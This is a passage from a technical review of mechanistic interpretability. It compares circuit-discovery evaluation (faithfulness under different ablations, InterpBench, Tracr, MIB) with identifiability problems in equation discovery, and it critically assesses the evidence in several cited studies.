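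The first experiment involved no search for circuits. Geng and colleagues took each known circuit and swapped some of its parts for parts outside it, keeping the size the same. For IOI, whose circuit has 963 connections in their representation, they swapped between one and 722 of them to make 180 variants, which form 16,110 pairs. With resampling, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. The ablation and the measure both had a large effect:

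| Share of pairs misranked | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by KL divergence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI, by logit difference | 2.9% | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| Greater-Than, by KL divergence | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Greater-Than, by logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |

On Greater-Than with zero ablation, KL did no better than random guessing, which would misrank about half of the pairs. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher were on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On IOI with zero ablation, the logit difference ranked the circuits in nearly reverse order. Neither measure is consistently safer, since with resampling the logit difference misranked fewer pairs than KL on IOI but more on Greater-Than.

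Geng and colleagues then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC deletes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. On the language-model tasks, KL with resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs of circuits from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. On InterpBench, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

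They attribute this to ablation giving the circuit's components some inputs that they would never receive in the intact network. A circuit may therefore score well because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods and restored the original signals on some of the connections outside the circuits. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups of connections down to 5%. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring 5% of the groups was enough for 60 pairs, and this typically involved only 17 connections.

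### How strong is the evidence?

The score $Q$ depends on an ablation, and Geng and colleagues always measure it with resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but not which of them is right. If they had measured $Q$ with zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

They do offer some support for their choice. The built-in InterpBench mechanisms have a $Q$ between 97% and 100%, and $Q$ generally falls as more of a known circuit is replaced, from 99% to 48% on IOI. But the published Docstring circuit matches its network's answers only 34% of the time, so for that task either the circuit or the measure is poor. The transformer that counts "x"s shows that even a built-in mechanism may be the right answer only for certain ablations. And Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a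 circuit can match a network's answers without sharing its mechanism.

The figures of 13.2% to 24.4% avoid the mismatch between ablations, because both the score and the yardstick use resampling. But most of the misranked pairs differed only slightly, with a median difference of 0.67 percentage points. With 100 prompts and three replacement prompts for each, that is two answers out of 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more, and a new set of test prompts could easily reverse many of the others. It would help to rank the circuits by $Q$ on the first 100 prompts too, and count how often that ranking disagrees with the one from the second 100. Some of the remaining disagreements may be like the 51% and 49% example, where the circuit with the wrong answer is arguably the better description of the model.

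The experiment with altered circuits is more convincing because its larger gaps are harder to attribute to a few unlucky prompts. When both measurements used resampling, 333 of its 2,879 misrankings on language-model tasks involved gaps of at least five points, as did 1,138 of 4,787 on InterpBench.

Reversing the ranking in 96 of 100 pairs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the search had up to 50 attempts per pair and only two rankings were possible. Restoring 80% of the missing signals also makes both circuits behave more like the full network. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. They could have applied the same search to 100 correctly ranked pairs to see how often it made the ranking wrong. They also didn't recalculate $Q$ after restoring the signals. The reversals usually carried over to new prompts, so the surrounding signals do affect which circuit scores higher,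 but this doesn't establish that restoring them generally favours the better circuit.

The evidence supports using KL with resampling to reject bad circuits, but not to choose between two good ones whose scores differ by a point or two. Zero ablation is hard to defend as a default.

### Faithfulness and fit error

Faithfulness, like fit error in equation discovery, measures how closely a small model agrees with a larger system. Neither measure is enough to show that the small model has the right structure. For example, an equation with the wrong terms can predict rates of change to within one part in a million, and the IOI circuit without its backup heads matched GPT-2 small more closely than the version that included them.

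A correct structure can also score badly in both fields. In symbolic regression, a correct formula can score badly because the optimiser chose poor constants, which is known as the "Good Structure, Bad Score" problem. A correct circuit can score badly because its components receive unsuitable replacement signals. SINDy reduces this problem by refitting the remaining coefficients each time it deletes a term. Standard circuit scoring does not refit anything after an ablation. Optimal ablation comes closest, because it fits the constants that replace the missing components, but it leaves the circuit itself unchanged.

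Faithfulness and completeness measure only the network's output, but circuit researchers can also test what happens inside it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* ablates a circuit's features in one layer and measures how much the activations of its features in later layers fall. In one network, the best circuits averaged 94% on faithfulness and 55% on this test, where random circuits scored 36%. The faithfulness and ablation scores aren't on the same scale, but the ablation score provides evidence about the circuit's internal connections that a faithfulness score can't.

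## Can a circuit be checked against a known answer?

Researchers can measure a circuit's faithfulness, completeness and minimality without knowing the correct circuit. Equation discovery allows a more direct test, in which they run a method on a system whose terms they already know, such as Lorenz's, and check whether it recovers them. To test circuit discovery this way, they have to build a network whose workings they know, either by writing its weights directly or by training it under tight constraints.

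### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match a transformer's parts. The compiler turns an operation on single tokens, such as checking whether a token is "x", into an MLP layer, and an operation that selects some positions and averages their values into an attention head.

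Tracr compiled the tiny transformer that computes the proportion of "x"s. The program first marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, so "xacx" becomes 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr represents these operations as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, and picks a hand-designed block of weights for each operation. It then arranges the blocks in layers, gives each variable its own directions in the shared running total, and writes out the weight matrices. In this example, two of the four layers do nothing, and the running total has 14 numbers per token, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

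The true circuit consists of the components and connections that the program needs. Anyone can read it off the program, except in cases like the position connection, where the ablation determines whether the connection belongs to the circuit. The drawback is that compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a direction.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

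Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with known circuits but more ordinary weights. They took 85 programs compiled by Tracr, plus a simplified version of the IOI circuit, and trained a new transformer to carry out each one. They assigned each attention step of a program to a randomly chosen head in the matching layer and left other heads unassigned. Training then rewarded three things:

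- The network gives the right output.
- If an assigned component's signal is replaced with its value on another input, the output changes exactly as it would if the same replacement were made in the program.
- If an unassigned component's signal is replaced in this way, the output does not change.

Only the last requirement is new. Without it, a network can meet the other two even though unassigned components help produce its output, and Gupta and colleagues found that this happened. They trained the 16 main networks until the last two requirements held in every validation case.

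The assigned components are the true circuit, though there is a little doubt about this. Under mean ablation only these components affected the output, but under zero ablation others did too. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, or just that zero ablation is unreliable. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the connections listed for a circuit can leave out contributions that its components make. InterpBench is therefore a more reliable reference for components than for connections, although most published scores are based on connections.

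In the benchmark *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) mostly compare discovery methods where nobody knows the right circuit, using four tasks in language models of up to eight billion parameters. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and calculate the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1. This area is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and lower is better. They also trained one InterpBench-style network with a built-in IOI circuit, and they check the connections themselves only in that network.

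Another part of MIB concerns what a component computes. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one. If some part of a network stores the carry, replacing its signal with the signal from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Seeing that change can support a guess about the network's algorithm, but the guess comes from the researchers, so it isn't a known answer. InterpBench's programs provide a known answer, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on them to test explanations of what a circuit's components do.

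### Scoring recovery

With a reference circuit, we can score a recovered circuit by precision, recall and exact recovery, just as we score the terms of an equation. Most discovery methods rank connections by importance, and the user must decide how many to keep. Researchers therefore often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of true connections kept (recall) against the share of false connections kept as the cutoff varies. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

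The area under the ROC curve can make a poor circuit look good, for the same reason that accuracy can overrate a recovered sparse equation. In a network with 1,000 connections, 20 of them in the true circuit, a threshold might keep 18 true connections and 22 false ones. That is an excellent point on the ROC curve, with 90% of the true connections kept and only 2.2% of the false ones, but more than half of the returned circuit is wrong. In GPT-2 small, which has about 32,000 connections, keeping 1% of the false ones would add roughly 320 false connections to the circuit.

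An area of 1 means that some threshold separates the true connections from the false ones. It doesn't guarantee exact recovery in practice, because the user would still have to guess the threshold on a new network.

### Results on built-in circuits

The newest comparison applies sparse regression to the network itself. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the lasso to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, and treats the non-zero coefficients as connections. On InterpBench's 16 main networks and its IOI network, the lasso averaged 3.16 wrong connections (missing or extra), compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. The lasso needs no ablations and took a third of EAP-IG's time.

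Missed connections made up 81% of the lasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. A researcher using these methods should therefore worry more about missing connections than false ones, at least in small networks like these. The averages don't show how often a method got a whole circuit right. The lasso also has its usual trouble telling correlated variables apart. When Yin and colleagues applied it to features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, which they attribute to the two ideas appearing in the same sentences.

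EAP and EAP-IG both estimate what would happen if a connection's signal $e$ were replaced with its value on another prompt. EAP assumes that the effect grows in a straight line:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{other}} - e_{\text{original}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where $L$ is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. It can score every connection with two forward runs of the network and one backward run, whereas exact patching needs a separate run for each connection. The estimate is poor if the effect levels off. For instance, if replacing a fraction $\lambda$ of the signal changes $L$ by $2\lambda - \lambda^2$, the slope at the start predicts a change of 2, but the full replacement changes $L$ by only 1. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points along the way, which gives the right answer in this example.

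Mueller and colleagues' results for IOI show how differently the methods can rank with and without a known answer:

| Method | ROC area, built-in circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
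| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the built-in circuit, with an area of 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss how they act together. The second explanation can't fully account for the result, because EAP also scores connections one at a time. Reversing the ranking would have scored 0.72, so the cause may be more systematic than noise, but it's hard to identify with only one network in that column.

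In their own 2024 comparison, Gupta and colleagues tested methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. ACDC and EAP-IG had the largest areas under the ROC curve, with no statistically significant difference between them, and plain EAP did badly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. Earlier tests, mostly on circuits found by people, had shown ACDC and subnetwork probing to be roughly level, so the built-in circuits helped to separate them.

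Methods have also recovered a few circuits exactly. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*) gives each connection a number between 0 (replaced by its value on another prompt) and 1 (left alone). It adjusts all the numbers together by gradient descent, to keep the outputs close to the full network's with as few open connections as possible, then rounds each number to 0 or 1. On two compiled programs, the "x" counter and one that reverses a list, it found every true connection and no others, using zero ablation. ACDC had already done this on both programs in 2023, also with zero ablation, after doing poorly with resampling (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*). Because several methods now solve these two tiny programs perfectly, we can no longer use them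 to determine which method is best.

Edge Pruning also found a circuit in a language model with 13 billion parameters. The circuit has 1,041 of the model's about 3.9 million connections and came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on logic puzzles. No reference circuit exists for that model, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,041 connections belong in the circuit.

### Circuits found by people

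The alternative is to check against a circuit that researchers have worked out by hand in an ordinarily trained network. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's connections for the Greater-Than task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC's precision against the human circuit was therefore perfect, but its recall can't be determined from this result. Such comparisons are still common. *IBCircuit* (2026) beats older methods at recovering the components of the IOI circuit but trails ACDC on Greater-Than, and *S^3martCirc* (2026) calls the IOI circuit the "ground truth".

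That label is too strong, because the IOI circuit failed the hardest version of its discoverers' own completeness test and so probably leaves out something the network uses. An incomplete reference penalises the better method. If the network really uses 25 connections and people found 20 of them, a method that returns all 25 has a precision of 0.8, while one that returns only those 20 has a precision of 1. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), which introduced EAP, acknowledges that imperfect human circuits add noise to its own comparison. It adds that the test can't be used for behaviours people haven't yet understood, which is where an automated method would be most useful.

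The ranking of two circuit-finding methods can reverse when the reference circuits change. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but ACDC did much better than EAP on InterpBench. Accurate estimates don't explain EAP's better results in the first comparison, since its scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching on the small network used for the Docstring task.

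### Three checks from MechRL

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, combines a human reference with two checks that don't need one. MechRL trains a program by trial and reward to delete connections from GPT-2 small while keeping its output the same. After training on 12 variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, Khadka froze the program and ran it on seven new behaviours, such as choosing "he" or "she" and matching verbs to subjects. Khadka then checked each circuit in three ways:

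| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Does the circuit contain the components that people had found? | 42 of 44, over the six behaviours with published components |
| Necessity | How faithful is the network after the circuit is ablated? | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Specificity | How faithful is a random circuit of the same size? | 0.00 for all seven |

On this scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than cutting every connection, so the circuits easily pass all three checks, though the checks are lenient.

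The recovery figure should be compared with chance, but the main results don't include that comparison. The circuits are large, with 480 to 1,175 connections, and each attention head in GPT-2 small is an endpoint of just over 400 of the network's 32,000 connections. If keeping any one of these counts as finding the head, 480 connections drawn at random would miss a given head only about once in 400 tries. On that definition, 42 out of 44 is no better than chance. A fairer test would check whether the circuit has the right connections between the components, or report how many other components it includes.

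Random circuits are also easy to beat, because a few hundred random connections seldom carry a usable signal from input to output. For a harder comparison, Khadka used circuits of the same size made from the connections that EAP-IG ranked highest. MechRL's circuits were at least as faithful as these on nine of ten behaviours, which is better evidence that it selected useful connections.

None of the three checks penalises surplus connections. On a task of completing simple syllogisms, MechRL's circuit passed with 1,175 connections and a faithfulness of 0.83, while ACDC's circuit reached 0.93 with 108 connections. Khadka acknowledges that MechRL's circuits aren't minimal and presents MechRL as evidence that circuit discovery can be learned once and reused. Anyone using the checks for another purpose should add one for precision.

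### Do artificial networks tell us anything about real ones?

Networks with built-in circuits might be quite different from those that ordinary training produces, and Gupta and colleagues tried to measure the difference. In the example they show, the distribution of weights in an InterpBench network is much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than the distribution in a Tracr network is. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. Across 11 tasks, the results for InterpBench networks correlated better with those for ordinary networks than the results for Tracr networks did. However, the ordinary networks were small and trained on the same simple tasks. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, while a language model performs thousands with the same components.

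Gupta and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a method which can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in large language models. This is a good argument if the artificial networks are easier in every respect that matters to the method, but they may not be. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had trained them to perfection, and that this could explain why EAP did so badly. An ordinary network might not have that problem. A failure on InterpBench should therefore count heavily against a method, but less so if it can be traced to how the networks were made.

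Success on InterpBench is less informative, because its training discourages the backup heads that made the IOI circuit so hard to complete. When training replaces the signal of an assigned head, the output has to change as the program specifies, and a backup head that took over would prevent that change. A method could therefore do very well on InterpBench and still miss every backup head in GPT-2 small.

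Made-up formulas raise a similar concern in symbolic regression, since a program tuned to tidy ones may struggle with messier laws. But invented formulas are the same kind of object as real laws, so researchers can make a benchmark more realistic by changing the formulas and how they sample the data. In networks built with a known answer, the artificial part is how the weights carry out the computation, and nobody knows how to make that realistic while keeping the answer certain.

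Equation discovery methods can also be tested on real measurements whose law scientists established by other means, such as Kepler's data on the planets. The nearest equivalent for circuits is a circuit that people found themselves, but they did so largely by patching and ablation, which most automated methods also use or approximate. If ablation is systematically misleading, the reference circuit and the automated result may agree because both are wrong in the same way.

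## Is there only one correct equation or circuit to find?

Scoring a recovered model against a reference makes sense only if there is one correct model and the evidence is enough to determine it. A model is identifiable if it is the only one in the class considered that is consistent with the available data or interventions. Many equations and circuits are not identifiable, even with perfect data.

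### Two laws for one spring

A mass on a frictionless spring obeys, in suitable units,

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = -x$$

where $x$ is the displacement and $v$ the velocity. If an experimenter pulls the mass out to $x = 1$ and lets go, $x^2 + v^2$ equals 1 at every later moment. Multiplying both right-hand sides by $x^2 + v^2$ therefore changes nothing on this trajectory, which also satisfies

$$\dot x = x^2v + v^3, \qquad \dot v = -x^3 - xv^2$$

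The second law contains none of the true terms, yet it predicts all the later motion perfectly. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) reports that such equations can pass a test on held-out data. Holding out the end of the recording doesn't help here, because the mass only revisits the same states. But if the experimenter pulls the mass out to $x = 2$, the true law predicts that it will oscillate at the same rate as before, while the false law predicts that it will oscillate four times as fast.

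A search limited to linear equations would never have returned the false law, so whether an equation is identifiable depends on the candidate library as well as the data.

### Linear systems, dense and sparse

By a well-known theorem, almost all linear systems, $\dot{\mathbf x} = A\mathbf x$, are identifiable from a single trajectory. In *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) explain that the theorem assumes the experimenter observes every variable continuously and without noise, and that nothing outside drives the system. "Almost all" means that if we draw every entry of $A$ from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting an unidentifiable system is zero. Matrices drawn this way are dense, since practically none of their entries is exactly zero.

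Even an identifiable system can have unlucky starting points. Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, give an example with two variables:

$$\dot x = x, \qquad \dot y = a\,x + y$$

If $x$ starts at zero, it stays there, and $y$ grows the same way whether $a$ is 0, 1 or 5. Because $a$ could be 0, the data don't even determine the support. A random start has no chance of landing exactly on $x = 0$, but starting close to it is also a problem. From $x = 0.001$ and $y = 1$, the values of $y$ for $a = 1$ and $a = 5$ differ by only 0.4% after one unit of time, which 1% measurement noise would hide.

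Sparse systems have a worse problem, which no choice of a single starting point can avoid. Casolo and colleagues make each entry of $A$ zero with probability $p$. Some variables may then have equations with no terms at all, so they never change. Suppose $u$ is always 2 and $w$ is always 3. The equations $\dot z = 3u$ and $\dot z = 2w$ both say that $z$ grows at a rate of 6, and parsimony can't choose between them because each has one term. The chance that at least two of the $n$ equations are empty is

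$$1 - (1-p^n)^n - n\,p^n(1-p^n)^{n-1}$$

which is a lower bound on the probability that the system is unidentifiable. With 80% zeros, it is about 53% for five variables and 29% for ten. In very large systems there is a sharp threshold at $p = 1 - \ln(n)/n$, where each equation has about $\ln n$ terms on average. Well above this sparsity, a random system is almost certainly unidentifiable. A network of 1,690 poplar genes that Casolo and colleagues cite has 99.7% zeros, against a threshold of 99.6%, though this is only a rough guide because the interactions between genes are neither linear nor random.

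The theory compares the true system with every other linear system, including dense ones, so a method designed to find sparse equations might still do better than the theory suggests. Casolo and colleagues tested SINDy and a neural network with a penalty on non-zero weights, using simulated systems of 3 to 50 variables. They kept only the fitted models that reproduced the trajectory well and counted the entries of $A$ that each model wrongly made zero or non-zero. For both methods, the share of wrong entries generally rose as the systems became sparser. SINDy did better on small, very sparse systems, but only because its cutoff sets most coefficients to zero and most of the true coefficients were zero.

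More starting points solve the problem for linear systems. Pan and Bölcskei prove that the starting points are sufficient if they span the state space, meaning that every possible state is a weighted sum of them. For any set of starting points that doesn't span it, they construct two different systems that produce the same trajectories from those points. In the example with $u$ and $w$, a second run with a different ratio of $u$ to $w$ would show which one drives $z$.

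Their guarantee for nonlinear equations is weaker. It assumes a known limit on how steeply the rates vary with the state, and complete, noise-free solutions from every starting point in some region. If the solutions of two equations differ by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, the equations may still differ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Ignoring constants, solutions that agree to within 0.0001 determine the equation only to within 0.01, and only inside that region.

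### Why chaos helps

*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) shows that an equation is unique within a class of functions closed under addition and subtraction unless some non-zero function in the class equals zero everywhere on the data. For the spring, $x^2 + v^2 - 1$ is such a function if the class includes polynomials. Recording a second oscillation, with an amplitude of 2, rules out the false law above. But $(x^2+v^2-1)(x^2+v^2-4)$ is zero on both recordings, so new false laws fit both. If the search allows polynomials of any degree, no finite number of amplitudes is enough to rule out every false law.

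Conservation of energy confines the spring's trajectory to a circle. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) conclude that conservative systems are inherently undiscoverable from data alone, and that chaos often makes discovery possible. They prove that the Lorenz system is discoverable within the class of analytic functions, which includes polynomials, exponentials and sines. In experiments on many systems, they found that models began to generalise beyond their training domain exactly when the system became chaotic.

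Their subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is too strong if applied to every class of equation. A dense linear system is not chaotic, yet one trajectory is enough to distinguish it from other linear systems. For the widest classes, even chaos doesn't guarantee a unique equation. According to Scholl and colleagues, uniqueness among all continuous functions requires data that come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, but a Lorenz trajectory, though chaotic, stays within a bounded region.

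Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may have hidden the problem because so many of their systems are chaotic. All 70 systems in the SINDy benchmark by Kaptanoglu and colleagues are chaotic, so its results may be too optimistic for machines that engineers design to behave regularly. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* notes that different systems also differ in the terms and complexity of their equations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of chaos. It proposes computing an eigenvalue from the data before any search, which takes little compute and indicates whether the data separate the candidate functions. When the separation is weak, more data, less noise or prior knowledge can help, but extra data doesn't help if two equations agree exactly on all the states the system visits.

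### Noise can make an ambiguous equation look unique

Partial differential equations can share solutions too. A single travelling wave that satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation also satisfies $u_t = -c\,u_x$, where $c$ is the wave's speed. Observing a taller wave would distinguish the two equations, because it would travel faster than $c$ under the Korteweg–de Vries equation but still at $c$ under the other.

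*Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok, 2024) studies how noise affects detecting when a function satisfies more than one differential equation. For example, $u = e^{ax+t}$ satisfies both $u_t = u$ and $u_t = u_x/a$, because $u_x$ is $a$ times $u$. The paper's test puts the measured values of $u$ and $u_x$ in two columns of a matrix and divides its smallest singular value by its largest. This ratio is zero if one column is a multiple of the other. Noise keeps the ratio from being exactly zero, so the paper derives thresholds for declaring the equation unique, declaring it non-unique or drawing no conclusion.

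In simulations with linear equations, the test correctly identified unique equations until the noise level reached 0.1, but non-unique ones only up to about 0.00001. For more general equations, the limits were about a millionth for unique equations and a billionth for non-unique ones. Random errors make two proportional columns look independent, so researchers who don't allow for noise when checking for ambiguity will tend to miss it. The thresholds also depend on constants that researchers would have to estimate.

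Even a proof that a method works in the limit may leave more than one equation that fits the data. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, prove that their method recovers a law consistent with the data as the measurements become complete and noise-free. With a suitable penalty, the method favours sparse laws, but it is guaranteed to recover the true law only under an additional identifiability condition.

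### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Circuit researchers can choose every input and inspect every neuron. Méloux and colleagues tested whether this protects them from these problems, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

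The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate whose outputs match the neuron's activations. The perfect circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations each on average, and 45,543 in total.

They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They replaced these neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. In all, 159 arrangements passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. This is more worrying than the number of circuits, because even an intervention test did not determine which algorithm the network uses.

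As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect arrangements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the counts did not change significantly beyond four gates.

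These counts are higher than the number of rival mechanisms. Adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another perfect circuit. A neuron that counts how many inputs are on, with activation 0, 1 or 2, can be crudely described as an OR gate if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. The circuit search also used a form of zero ablation and required only correct answers, with no test of completeness. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation.

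Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models. In their copying task, the model is given a sequence of random words, followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They drew the words from four bands based on how often each word occurs in the training text, and used a mixed set as a control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

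The circuits had different connections. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average only 38% of the connections that appeared in either, and circuits from different bands shared 37%. But the connections found for only one band were useful for all of them. Adding these connections to a core common to every condition produced an improvement on other bands that was 81% to 97% as large as on the band they came from. Activations from different bands were also interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many circuits that carry out the same computation.

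Bayat Makou and colleagues' best supporting evidence is a control experiment. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same methods detected that difference, so they can distinguish mechanisms at least when the difference is large. They would miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The circuits for different word-frequency bands also weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rarer-word circuits being larger.

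Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale imagines two auditors who analyse the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied seven settings, including the ablation and the performance measure. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mostly uses, and 73.2% of pairs of circuits gave different statements. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections.

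In a reply to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Mahale argues that if the circuits carried out the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale's evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two circuits agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and here it was 0.015.

This is weaker evidence of rival mechanisms than it appears. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. A circuit with 51% accuracy is close to guessing between the two names, so it doesn't explain the behaviour, and there is no reason to expect its answers to match another circuit's. The more accurate circuits also had low kappas, but GPT-2 small hardly ever makes a mistake on this task, so most of their errors must come from what the search removed. Two circuits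 can make different errors because they have lost different parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, kept their settings fixed, and in all but the smallest model every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

The conflict between "early layers" and "late layers" may have a similar explanation. The IOI heads work in stages, from earlier layers to later ones, and circuits of different sizes could emphasise different stages. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored any mention of size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. This figure is fairer but still too high for an audit, and it comes from one model and one task.

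### What an intervention can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* studies which claims about a mechanism a finite number of interventions can establish. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer. To test a set, the researcher replaces its heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs on a prompt that has a different answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The set is sufficient if the model switches more than, say, 90% of the time.

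*Same behavior, different mechanism* proves that any procedure sure to certify a true claim needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Here $\alpha$ is the risk of certifying a false claim that the researcher will accept. $D^*$ measures how much evidence each intervention provides, on average, against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If some such mechanism would give identical results in every permitted experiment, $D^*$ is zero and no number of interventions is enough.

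Suppose a set of heads works 95% of the time. The hardest false alternative to rule out is that it works exactly 90% of the time. $D^*$ is the KL divergence between these two cases, about 0.017, so a researcher who accepts a 5% risk needs at least 180 interventions on average. This minimum falls to 42 if the set works 99% of the time and rises to about 5,200 if the set works 91% of the time.

The study then audited seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks, registering in advance each claim and the number of interventions it was predicted to need. It certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. This is good evidence that researchers can settle precise claims about mechanisms in models of this size. It doesn't show that the circuits are unique, because each claim is only that *some* small set is sufficient, and other sets may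 be too.

Showing that no smaller set is sufficient takes far more work, since the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. The study certified all 118 claims of this kind, and in six of the 16 combinations of model and task it found the exact size of the smallest sufficient set. For recalling a country's capital, that set had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three heads in models from the same family with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

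A narrow question about a circuit can also have a single answer. The study examined IOI in five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90% threshold, while GPT-2 small itself needed three heads. The interventions revealed this difference between networks even though the accuracies were nearly the same, so it is not a failure of identifiability. But the answer depends on the threshold, since at 95% some of the five models also needed three heads.

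### Reporting a class of answers

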